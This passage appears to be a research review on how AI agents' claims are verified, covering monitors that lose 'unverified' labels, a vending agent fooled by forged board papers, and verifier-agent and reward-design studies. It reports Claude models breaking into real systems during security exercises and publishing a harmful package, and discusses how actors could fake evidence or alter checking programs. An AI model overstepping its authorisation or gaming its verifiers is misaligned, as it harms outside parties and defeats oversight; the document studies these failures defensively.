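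A better summariser kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. This may be partly because the summaries often moved the warning to the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the authorisation.

The label was a poor safeguard even while it was in place, because the monitors also refused 47% to 100% of a set of 16 harmless requests. They could only approve or refuse, so they could not check whether anyone had given permission. A monitor that could query the permissions database would have less need to either trust everyone or refuse everyone.

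Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation worked for two Qwen models, but it made a smaller Qwen model more sensitive to the loss of the label and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu suggests storing the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, so that no model can drop it when paraphrasing the claim, but didn't build or test this. Most of the monitors were small, with 14 billion weights or fewer, and stronger models may handle the warnings better.

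### Forged board papers

According to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent called Claudius began running a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom in mid-November 2025. It used Anthropic's Claude model to order stock, set prices and answer requests over a chat program. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the trial as a test in an adversarial environment that the company did not control.

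The Wall Street Journal confirms that a reporter used forged documents. She sent Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a duty to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. She also made up notes of a board meeting. According to the forgeries, the board had halted all for-profit sales and suspended the powers of Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that supervised Claudius. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything in the machine became free.

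The supervisor ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic acknowledges, had many of the same blind spots. It also heard about the board's decision only through Claudius, so it was not an independent check. A search of Delaware's company register or a question to Andon Labs, the start-up that had set up the machine, might have exposed the forgery. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages also contributed by making it harder for the model to keep track of its goals.

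Anthropic had some success with compulsory checks in its own offices. It instructed Claudius to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the offers became more realistic. These checks dealt with careless estimates, but would not have caught a forged document about who was in charge.

### Security exercises on the real internet

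In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computer. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this error and said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it published a fuller assessment of the three incidents it had by then studied in depth, and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards seeing a simulation and that they had acted recklessly.

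In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, although most of the evidence pointed the other way. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged only about 1% of it to be real in its reasoning. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but explained it away during the task.

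Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and more evidence might not have changed its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

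The other two models failed differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but this may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the two shared a name, and rarely questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Checking whether the attack was authorised would therefore probably have helped Opus 4.7 more than further evidence that its surroundings were real would have helped Mythos 5.

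Instructions to check may also become less effective during a long task. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. An agent told to verify evidence at the start of a day's work may have the same problem.

These findings come from a few runs, and Anthropic investigated its own models, often using other language models as graders. METR, an evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Both newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

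Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Checking the network connection could have shown whether that was true.

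## Verifier agents that inspect the live system instead of the recording

An AI agent's report that it has finished a computer task is a claim. The artifact is the recording of the agent's work, usually screenshots and a log of clicks and keystrokes. Another AI model can judge the work by reading the recording or by using the computer to look at the result.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the recording wasn't enough to tell whether a task had been done. A user asked an *actor*, the agent that does the task, to turn on "Do Not Disturb" mode on an Ubuntu desktop. The actor opened the notification panel, where the switch was off, and clicked it. The panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The actor reported success, but the click may have missed, or the panel may have timed out first.

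A judge that sees only the recording has to guess whether the click worked. If it is cautious, it could reject the run for lack of proof, but then it would also reject runs in which the same click had worked. Cui and colleagues used a *verifier agent*, an agent that checks whether the actor did the task. It found nothing decisive in the screenshots, so it looked at the live screen and saw a software update notification that Do Not Disturb should have suppressed. After first opening the wrong menu, it found the notification panel and saw that Do Not Disturb was still off. It then confirmed this by typing system commands.

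### Finding the evidence

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits such checks between two models. A reasoner turns the user's request into a probing task with an expected result. If the actor had to take two photos, for example, the probing task is to find the new photos, and the reasoner expects two in the gallery. An evaluator agent does this search on the phone. It then summarizes the actor's recording and its own findings as short claims, and the reasoner works out which claims confirm or contradict each other.

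Checking a task is often easier than doing it, because the evaluator only has to reach the right page. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, one agent completed 67% of the probing tasks in about 6 steps each, but 54% of the original tasks in about 15 steps each. ProRe's verdicts on three actors were 93.7% accurate on average, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used recordings.

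A simple version of the method did much worse. Asking the evaluator to look for whatever would settle the question cut false acceptances from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs, but raised false rejections from 3.4% to 7.9%. An evaluator that looks for the photos in the wrong place may conclude that they don't exist. Planning the probes better and comparing claims brought false rejections back to 3.4%, with false acceptances also at 3.4%. With some weaker evaluators, accuracy fell to about 86%, below the 88.8% that the reasoner achieved without probing.

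Cui and colleagues' system, VAGEN, gives the whole job to one agent and probes only when the recording leaves the question open. Another model first summarises the actor's log, keeping what the actor saw and did but dropping its plans and intentions. The verifier agent then works from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

1. It reads the summary and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if they are clear enough.
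2. Otherwise it looks at earlier screenshots from the steps that seem most relevant.
3. If it is still unsure, it examines the live system, preferably with system commands or short programs, and otherwise by clicking through the menus.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the actor. VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of runs, compared with 87.3% for ProRe and 84.7% for the best judge of recordings. Of the runs accepted by AndroidGen, another judge of recordings, 92.6% were real successes, compared with 94.0% for VAGEN. But AndroidGen recognised only 77% of the successful runs, while VAGEN recognised 95%.

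The recording is still useful to an agent with live access. VAGEN's accuracy, measured against the benchmark's own labels, fell from 83.1% to 80.5% without earlier screenshots and to 78.5% without the tools for examining the live system. Better verdicts also made better rewards for training an actor, whose success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's verdicts and to 30.5% with ProRe's.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic verifier agent, IRA, which first lists the conditions that should hold if the actor succeeded. It then checks each one by reading files and settings or by using the application, and marks it as satisfied only if it finds explicit evidence. In one run, the actor had changed a spreadsheet through a system command, but the open window had not refreshed. A judge looking at the screenshot saw the old values and wrongly rejected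 the run, whereas IRA read the file and found the new ones.

On 321 desktop runs, IRA with GPT-5.5 was 86.9% accurate, compared with 78.5% when the same model saw only the first and last screenshots. The test favours live inspection, since 281 of the 321 tasks concern files or settings that a screenshot may not show. The improvement came mainly from recognising successful runs. IRA rejected 22% of them, while the best judge of screenshots rejected 35%. IRA accepted 5% of failed runs, and the screenshot judge accepted 6%. In ProRe's tests, however, the final gain came from catching false reports of success.

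Shi and colleagues also found that access to the live system can backfire. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, recognised far fewer successes when it could only click around the screen than when it saw only screenshots. With a list of conditions and tools for reading files, it did better than the screenshot judge. Actors trained on IRA's verdicts reached a 34.0% success rate, close to the 34.9% of actors trained with a checking script for each task.

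### What counts as evidence in Sun et al.'s VeriCUA

Sun et al.'s VeriCUA, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, uses existing models without further training to collect evidence, then applies fixed rules to that evidence. It is unrelated to Wang et al.'s VeriCUA, which is a trained verifier.

Suppose a user asks for a note containing a certain text, and the actor reports that it has saved one. Sun et al.'s verifier agent goes through four stages:

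1. **Context inspection.** It finds out which applications the device has, where they keep their files and how they organise their databases. This may reveal where the notes application stores its notes.
2. **Rubric.** It writes a list of requirements, such as "a note exists" and "the note contains this text". Every mandatory requirement must follow from the user's request. The storage folder is only a place to look, so a note saved elsewhere can still count.
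3. **Choice of checks.** It picks a screenshot, a file read or a database query for a requirement that is still open, and uses the result to choose the next check.
4. **Arbitration.** A program with fixed rules combines the findings. One direct reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but it takes two separate probes to refute one. The verifier accepts the run if every mandatory requirement is met and rejects it if any is refuted. Otherwise it abstains.

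The rules distinguish *asserted evidence* from *attested evidence*. Asserted evidence is what the claimant says happened, such as the actor's completion message. Sun et al. also count a screenshot taken just before an action as asserted, since it shows only what the actor was about to do. Attested evidence is an observation of the resulting state, such as a later screenshot or the contents of a saved file.

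Asserted evidence can help the verifier decide where to look, but it is never enough on its own to mark a requirement as met. In the Do Not Disturb case, the actor's report of success and the screenshot of the panel before the click are both asserted evidence. The later screenshot of the desktop is attested evidence, but it doesn't show the switch. Under these rules, the run cannot pass until the verifier has looked at the setting.

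The software that runs the checks attaches these labels, so the model cannot turn a claim into an observation by rewording it. The software also throws out any finding that cites a check the verifier never made. This is close to what Hu proposed after finding that summaries drop the word "unverified". *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a similar safeguard. Each claim must cite the location of its evidence, and a program fetches the content there. The program itself compares exact values, such as a savings goal of $20,000. It sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the fetched content.

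Sun et al. compared their system with a model that judged the final screenshot and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. The table gives the share of failed runs that each one accepted. The tasks in ScienceBoard use scientific software.

| | Judge of the final screenshot | Generated script | Sun et al.'s VeriCUA | Runs that VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
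| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

On AndroidWorld and OSWorld, VeriCUA's false-acceptance rate is half that of the screenshot judge. The AndroidWorld result rests on very few runs. The paper's appendix lists three false acceptances by VeriCUA among 41 failed runs, so the judge's rate implies about six. OSWorld provides better evidence, with 28 false acceptances by VeriCUA and 56 by the judge.

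VeriCUA abstained on about a fifth of the runs in these two collections, and Sun et al. scored every abstention as a rejection. This lowers the false acceptance rate, because an abstention on a failed run counts as a correct answer. The published OSWorld figures imply about 79 abstentions, 37 of them on failed runs. Of the roughly 164 failed runs that VeriCUA decided, it accepted 28, or 17%. That is still well below the screenshot judge's 27.9%, but the judge had to answer every time and might also have done better if it could abstain.

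Sun et al. estimate that about 18 of the 28 apparent mistakes were real successes that OSWorld's official script had wrongly marked as failures. The screenshot judge's 56 may include similar cases, so this correction doesn't show that VeriCUA's advantage is larger than the table shows.

Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA reach a decision on more runs. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs when it could use only the screen, and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It made three false acceptances either way.

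### How good a judge of recordings can be

The screenshot judge in that comparison is a weak example of its kind because it was given only the last image. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a much stronger one for web tasks. Their Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria before it receives the run, scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones closely. It accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while two older judges accepted at least 45% and 22%. Those judges also used older models, which may explain part of the difference.

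These rates aren't directly comparable with Sun et al.'s because the tasks and actors were different. Human labellers in Rosset and colleagues' test also judged recorded runs, so they too could have missed a failure if the recording didn't show whether a setting had changed.

A recording can also reveal things that a check of the final state may miss. Suppose an actor buys the right laptop but adds a warranty that nobody asked for. A verifier agent that only looks for the laptop in the order history will find it and approve the run. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass through the recording to look for such unrequested side effects. On the web, a recording may also be the only evidence available, because the decisive records are on a company's server that the verifier can't access.

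### When the actor gathers its own proof

The live system may no longer exist when somebody wants to check the work. Developers often run actors in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer, and delete it afterwards. *SmartSnap* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, therefore trains the actor to collect evidence while it still has access. The verifier reads only the request, the actor's final message and the evidence it submits.

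Each piece of evidence consists of an action and the system's immediate response. The actor selects pieces by their numbers in the log, and a program copies them out, so the actor cannot rewrite them. The actor can also take extra steps to produce better evidence. After installing a browser extension, for instance, it might look for the extension's icon in the toolbar, because the installation window closing doesn't prove that the installation worked.

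The verifier must assume that something happened only if the evidence shows it. In training, the actor earned 0.2 points for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the verifier accepted that the task was complete. It lost points for submitting too much evidence, and by the end of training it averaged about 1.5 pieces per task.

Judging two screenshots takes much less compute than reading a whole run or exploring a live system. IRA with GPT-5.5 used a median of 14,900 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, compared with about 3,050 for the same model judging two screenshots. A few long investigations raised IRA's average to 59,500. Sun et al.'s VeriCUA used about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run in one AndroidWorld test. ProRe cost about $0.06 per task, which is cheap for checking an important result but adds up over millions of training runs.

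SmartSnap can use anything the actor has access to, which may include an account that a separate verifier agent cannot enter or a confirmation message that vanishes after two seconds. A verifier agent that arrives later has to rely on whatever the actor's work left behind.

The disadvantage is that the claimant decides what the verifier sees. An actor could save a contact, delete it by accident and submit the earlier screen on which the contact appears. It could also delete the requested photo along with ten others, and show only that the requested one is gone. The evidence would be genuine in both cases. The rule against assumptions stops the verifier from imagining a success, but doesn't help it detect a later mistake. The penalty for long submissions may even encourage the actor to leave out unfavorable details.

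The training results are promising but don't settle how serious this problem is. On AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, SmartSnap raised the success rate of the model Qwen3-8B from 10.1% to 36.2%. A separate model scored the complete runs, so selective evidence could not have inflated these rates directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training tasks reached 19.6%. The SmartSnap paper doesn't compare the method with reinforcement learning under a different verifier, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from gathering evidence. It also doesn't report how often the verifier accepted a failed run.

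One way to combine the methods would be to use the actor's evidence as a guide and have a verifier agent independently check a random sample of runs. The actor would then gain less by leaving things out, if it could not predict which runs the verifier would check.

### Programs that read the application's state

For many tasks, a program can check the result without a model's judgement. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built checking programs for 33 desktop applications and used them in 1,000 tasks. The programs read saved files, databases and the applications' own interfaces. Each task has about seven checks on average, and the actor's reward is the share of them it passes.

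Wei and colleagues compared these programs with human judgements of 120 runs. The programs matched the human judgement on 113 runs, and a model that read the recordings matched it on 95. The model tended to miss small errors on crowded screens. For example, if an actor types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot can look almost right, but a program that reads the file will detect the error.

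The programs first needed a lot of correction. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdict with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of them. The team's automatic procedure fixed 68 of those 76. On the human-labelled runs, agreement rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The procedure cannot find errors that the program and the model share.

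Even established scripts written by people make such errors. Cui and colleagues had two people review the runs that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had marked as failures. Both agreed that 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs had succeeded, about a fifth of all the runs the scripts had rejected. In one task, the actor had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg". A verifier agent is more likely to recognise an unexpected but valid answer.

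Appearance is also hard for programs to check. A drawing file may list two boxes and an arrow without showing whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because each had at least one requirement that needed a visual judgement. Their agreement figures therefore apply to tasks chosen partly because a program could check them.

Their software also tries to save the actor's work before checking it, so an actor that forgot to save may pass. This is reasonable if the aim is to test the editing, but if the user asked for a saved document, the check would need to run before any automatic save.

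### Disturbing the system under test

A verifier agent with a mouse and keyboard can change the result it is supposed to check. Shi and colleagues replayed each recorded run, let the evaluator inspect the system, and then ran the task's official script to get the correct label. The scripts marked 171 of the 321 runs as successes when the judges only looked at screenshots, but 152 after IRA had inspected the systems using GPT-5.5. Imperfect replays may explain some of the difference, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can alter the system.

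The scoring method can hide this kind of damage. If IRA accidentally undid a correct change and then reported a failure, the script would find the change missing and count the verdict as right. Running the script before and after the inspection would show how often this happened.

Cui and colleagues told VAGEN not to change anything when it checked the same system several times, and used another model to help enforce the rule. Sun et al. depended less on the model following instructions. Their verifier agent can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the software compares digests of the relevant stored data from before and after the checks. Reading the clipboard disturbs the screen, so the verifier does that last. On AndroidWorld, they also saved a snapshot of the phone after each run. Restoring it takes about fifteen seconds and lets every check start from the same state. But restoring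 the phone cannot reverse a change on an outside server, such as marking an email as read.

### What the machine's own records cannot show

A message in the "Sent" folder shows that the mail program recorded it as sent, but not that anyone received it. Similarly, a refund agent's database may list a payment that the bank later rejected. Even with complete access to the agent's computer, a verifier agent would have to ask the recipient or the bank.

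Verifiers often have incomplete access to the live system. Sun et al. had administrator access to their test phones and could read the applications' private databases, which an ordinary checking service usually couldn't do. VAGEN had no system commands on phones and had to use the screen. Some events also leave no trace in the final state. If an actor opened and closed a private document, a recording might show this, but a later inspection of the files would not.

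These studies tested verifiers on ordinary actors that made mistakes, not on actors trying to fool the verifier. An actor that can write to a database could add an entry that falsely marks a task as complete, so the database is an independent channel only if the actor cannot write to it. Sun et al.'s VeriCUA would still treat that entry as attested evidence, because the label records how the verifier obtained the information, not who could have written it.

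The checking tools may also be exposed, because Wei and colleagues' software copies the checking program into the sandbox before the actor starts. A capable actor might find the program and change it, or do only what it tests. Using another computer to examine a copy of the disk would protect the checking program, but it wouldn't reveal which database entries were false.

The actor and the verifier agent can also share a model. Sun et al. used Gemini 3 Flash for both in their main live tests, and Cui and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both in one of theirs. Dai and colleagues see this as an advantage because improving the model improves both agents. But if the model misunderstands a request, the verifier agent may share the misunderstanding and approve a wrong result even after opening the right file. The supervisor of Anthropic's vending machine similarly accepted the same forged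 papers as the agent it supervised.

VAGEN was about as accurate on runs by a different model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (93.4%), as on runs by its own model (92.9%). This is mildly reassuring, but the two actors failed at different rates and probably in different ways. A better test would have verifier agents based on several models judge the same runs, and count how often each approved a result that came from the actor misreading the request.

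## Training agents to seek independent evidence

Most of the verifier agents described so far used existing models that followed written instructions. Developers can also train agents to check claims, but ordinary post-training hardly changed how often search agents adopted false results, and a reward that favours useful checks is hard to write.

### The reward problem

The simplest reward gives one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. On average this favours checking, because an agent that checks is right more often. But a lucky guess earns the same point as a verdict based on evidence, and training makes both more likely. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. An agent lifts cups 1 and 3 without finding it, then guesses cup 4. It gets the full point if the guess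 is right, but if the cylinder is under cup 2, the failure counts against every step, including the two sensible lifts.

The incentive to check also depends on the training cases. Suppose the photo alone leads to the right verdict in 95% of simulated refund claims, and querying the carrier raises this to 97%. The query then raises the agent's average reward by only 0.02 points, so a penalty of 0.03 per query would train it never to query the carrier.

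Developers often penalise tool calls during training because the calls take time and money. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) examined MMSearch-R1, an agent trained with a penalty for searching. On 2,000 questions about pictures, the agent skipped a necessary search in over 10% of cases and searched unnecessarily in over 30%. A larger penalty would reduce unnecessary searches but also discourage necessary ones.

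Sathish and colleagues instead penalize only avoidable searches. Before training, the model answers each question once without tools. If it gets the answer right, any later attempt that searches on that question earns a tenth of the usual reward for a correct answer. But one lucky guess is enough to mark a question as needing no search. In the refund example, if the training set were full of crude fakes, nearly every claim would be marked that way.

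The agent also gets a higher reward for correctly judging which search results are useful. During training, a stronger model that knows the answer supplies the correct judgements. This part of the reward counts only when the final answer is right, so the agent can't earn it just by appearing to check. But this also means that when the final answer is wrong, a careful check earns no more than a careless one.

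Rewarding each check creates the opposite problem. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that scores every search separately. The agent earns points when a search changes the system's estimate of whether the claim is true, or makes that estimate more reliable. It also earns 0.05 for each new piece of evidence, up to four pieces, and 0.1 for an authoritative source. Each search loses it 0.01. If the evidence bonus applies in full, a search that returns four new items but changes neither the estimate nor its reliability still earns 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The agent therefore has a reason to keep searching until it reaches the limit of five searches, and four copies of one article may earn as much as four separate reports. The complete system was 4 to 24 percentage points more accurate than competing methods, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its searches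 were useful.

### Wang et al.'s VeriCUA

Wang et al.'s VeriCUA uses a reward between these extremes to train a verifier agent for computer tasks. A small language model, the judge, decides what to check and when to stop. A separate agent, the probe, runs the checks on the live system. Training changes only the judge, so any improvement must come from its decisions.

1. The judge reads the task, a list of the actor's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five conditions that should hold if the actor succeeded, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
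2. If all the conditions are satisfied, the verdict is success. A single violated condition means failure.
3. Otherwise, the probe takes the unresolved conditions and has up to 15 steps to look for evidence.
4. The judge reads what the probe found, then gives a verdict or asks for a second and final round.

Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same problem. A verifier can't easily make several attempts, because each one would have to start from the exact state the actor left the computer in. Replaying the actor's clicks may not reproduce that state, screenshots don't show all of it, and probing changes it. Wang et al. therefore make one attempt per final state and compare it with attempts on other final states in the same batch. An attempt's score is its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation.

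A single attempt can't show whether the judge would have reached the same verdict without the probe. The reward therefore depends on whether the judge used the probe and whether its verdict matched the task's official checking script.

| Verdict | Probe used | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | +1.0 |
| Correct | Yes | +0.7 |
| Wrong | No | −0.7 |
| Wrong | Yes | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain, or unreadable | Either | −1.0 |

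The schedule implies a rule for when to probe. Let *p* be the chance that a verdict based on the recording is right, and *q* the chance that it is right after probing. Leaving aside uncertain verdicts, the judge expects 1.7*p* − 0.7 without the probe and *q* − 0.3 with it, so it should probe when

*q* > 1.7*p* − 0.4.

Even if the probe always reveals the truth (*q* = 1), using it raises the expected reward only when *p* is below about 0.82. A judge that is 85% sure does better by giving its verdict at once. The schedule also rewards some useless probing when the judge is unsure. A judge that is only 50% sure has an expected reward of 0.15 without the probe and 0.20 with it, even if the probe finds nothing. A designer who cared more about false acceptances could change the reward values to move both limits.

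Wang et al. first trained the judge to imitate about 1,270 successful verifications by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on 280 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The table below shows how often several judges agreed with the official scripts. None of the judges had trained on the mobile or web tasks.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
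|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| 4B model, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| The same 4B model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| 1B model, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

All the prompted judges in the table average about 68–70%, although GPT-5.4 is far larger than the 4B model (about 4 billion weights). Training raised the 4B model to 74.1%. It only matched GPT-5.4 on the desktop tasks, so its lead over that model comes from the phone and web tasks.

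The averages overstate the evidence for transfer. Compared with the same model before training, agreement rose by 8.3 points on desktop tasks, 4.0 on phone tasks and 1.3 on web tasks. The phone and web tests had only 100 runs each, so the web result is compatible with no improvement.

The desktop result depended on probing the live system. Without probing, the trained judge agreed with the scripts on 74.1% of OSWorld runs (coincidentally the same as its overall average). With up to two rounds of probing, agreement rose to 82.0%, mostly because of the first round. Imitation produced about two-thirds of the total improvement from training, raising agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning produced the rest.

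Training also improved the judge's choice of checks. In one task, the actor had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console, and the recording didn't show the setting. The trained judge named the condition to check and the menu where the probe could find the setting, and the probe confirmed it in two steps. When a request named only the condition, the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. Wang et al. also examined 33 cases in which the decisive evidence was missing from the recording but still available on the computer. When the probe followed the trained judge's requests, 62% of its actions found relevant evidence, compared with 48% when it followed GPT-5.4's.

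This training does not teach the judge a general preference for independent evidence, because the reward is highest for a correct verdict reached without the probe. The judge learns to rely on the recording whenever similar recordings were sufficient in training. When Wang et al. used the trained judge to reward a new actor, the judge called the probe in 4.3% of cases, compared with 5.7% for the untrained judge. It was also more accurate (81.4% against 77.8%), so probing less was sensible there. But the actors it was trained on made honest mistakes. If an actor learned to leave convincing screenshots behind, a judge trained this way might accept them without probing.

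The effect on that new actor was small. With the trained judge, the actor solved 47.1% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 45.7% with the untrained judge, a difference of four tasks.

### Rewarding truth or fidelity to evidence

Wang et al.'s reward still doesn't distinguish justified verdicts from lucky ones. Sin and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each decision against the evidence available at the time. In their cups game, an agent that has lifted cups 1 and 3 should consider the cylinder equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The simulator can calculate these probabilities exactly because it has access to every possible arrangement and to what the agent has seen. It removes the arrangements that contradict the observations and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

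An agent's belief can be rewarded for matching the truth or for matching the evidence. Suppose the cylinder is under cup 4, but the agent's evidence only narrows the location to cups 2 and 4. A reward based on the true location gives full marks to "cup 4" and half marks to "cups 2 and 4", so the agent scores higher for a belief it had no grounds to hold. A reward based on the exact probabilities given the evidence scores "cups 2 and 4" higher.

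Sin and colleagues apply the second principle to actions in a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB). A program given the exact probabilities, but not the hidden answer, calculates how strongly to favour each action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the figure for the action it takes. With two cups left, lifting either one earns about 0. Naming cup 4 earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there. Once the evidence settles the answer, an unnecessary step lowers the reward only slightly, so the agent mainly learns not to answer too early.

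They trained three vision-language models on simple games and tested them on new versions of those games and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points, from 25.6% to 42.7%. Two common methods that rewarded only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points. A third method, in which a language model that knew the hidden answer also graded the agent's stated beliefs, raised accuracy by 7.9 points. The comparison with the third method suggests that rewarding fidelity to evidence works better, but the methods also differed in their learning algorithms and in how agents stated their beliefs, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

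The models improved because they investigated longer before answering. Training reduced the share of answers given before the evidence was sufficient from 76–87% to 44–46%. At the same level of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than before, and they didn't choose more informative steps. On the training games, a first step raised the probability of the correct answer by 15.6 points before training and 14.8 points after.

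The models also wrote down which answers they still considered possible. Before training, they often listed several answers and then gave one anyway. Depending on the model and benchmark, this happened on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several answers. After training, it happened on 0.1% to 2.2% of them. Earlier experiments with false tool results found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, so this kind of training might help there too.

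Rewarding the written beliefs as well did not raise accuracy. When one model with this extra reward had written down a single possibility, it answered on 98% of turns where the evidence supported that conclusion and on 95% of turns where it didn't. Rewarding an agent for describing its evidence well may therefore improve its descriptions without improving its decisions.

RLVB needs a simulator that can calculate the exact probabilities. Every observation in these games was true, but a refund simulator would have to include fake photos and unreliable records. If its designer specified that a marketplace's damage report repeats the buyer's complaint, reading the report would not change the probabilities. An agent that gave its verdict right after reading it would score no better than one that had never read it. The designer would have to know which sources copy one another, and the agent would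 have to infer this from what it observes.

### Repeated claims

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) study copying. They tested search agents on questions that require at least two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The agents could make up to four searches of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and each returned three passages. The researchers then added "echoes", short paraphrases of one false answer with no supporting evidence. The original passage with the right answer stayed in the collection.

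In a test of five untrained models and seven released agents trained by reinforcement learning, adding eight echoes changed 58% to 73% of the answers that the agents had got right without them. In effect, the agents treated the echoes as independent sources.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made this somewhat worse. Search-R1, a widely used agent rewarded for matching the correct answer exactly, switched to the false answer four to five points more often than the model it came from. Training reduced admissions of ignorance much more. Yang, Zeng and Li trained a model with the same recipe and tested it without the evidence needed to answer. The training cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 47% to between 3% and 14%. An exact-match reward scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so guessing can only raise the score.

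The echoes worked mainly by ending the search early. They filled the top search results, and the agents stopped once they found a passage that contained an answer. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches on the original collection and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false. Three of the models switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they found the original passage, no more than with a single echo, and 70% to 85% of the time when they missed it. Questions with an easily found passage may be easier in other ways too, so finding the passage may not explain the whole difference.

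EchoSpec's training has two stages. A larger model first solves questions with a hint that lists the articles to look for. The researchers remove the hint from its successful searches, and the smaller model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, original passage found | +1 |
| Correct answer, original passage not found | +0.25 |
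| Declines to answer, and the evidence is missing | +1 |
| Declines to answer, but the evidence exists | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent also receives an evidence bonus of 0.3 for finding the original passage and up to 0.15 for finding the articles that lead to it. The bonus doesn't depend on the agent's answer, so it rewards the search without encouraging a guess. Extra searches earn nothing unless they find one of these passages, which avoids the incentive that *ToE* creates for pointless searching. But the designer has to know in advance which passages count.

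The penalty for a wrong answer is mild. If the agent has found the evidence, answering is worthwhile when its chance of being right exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Without the original passage, the threshold is 0.1/0.35, or about 29%.

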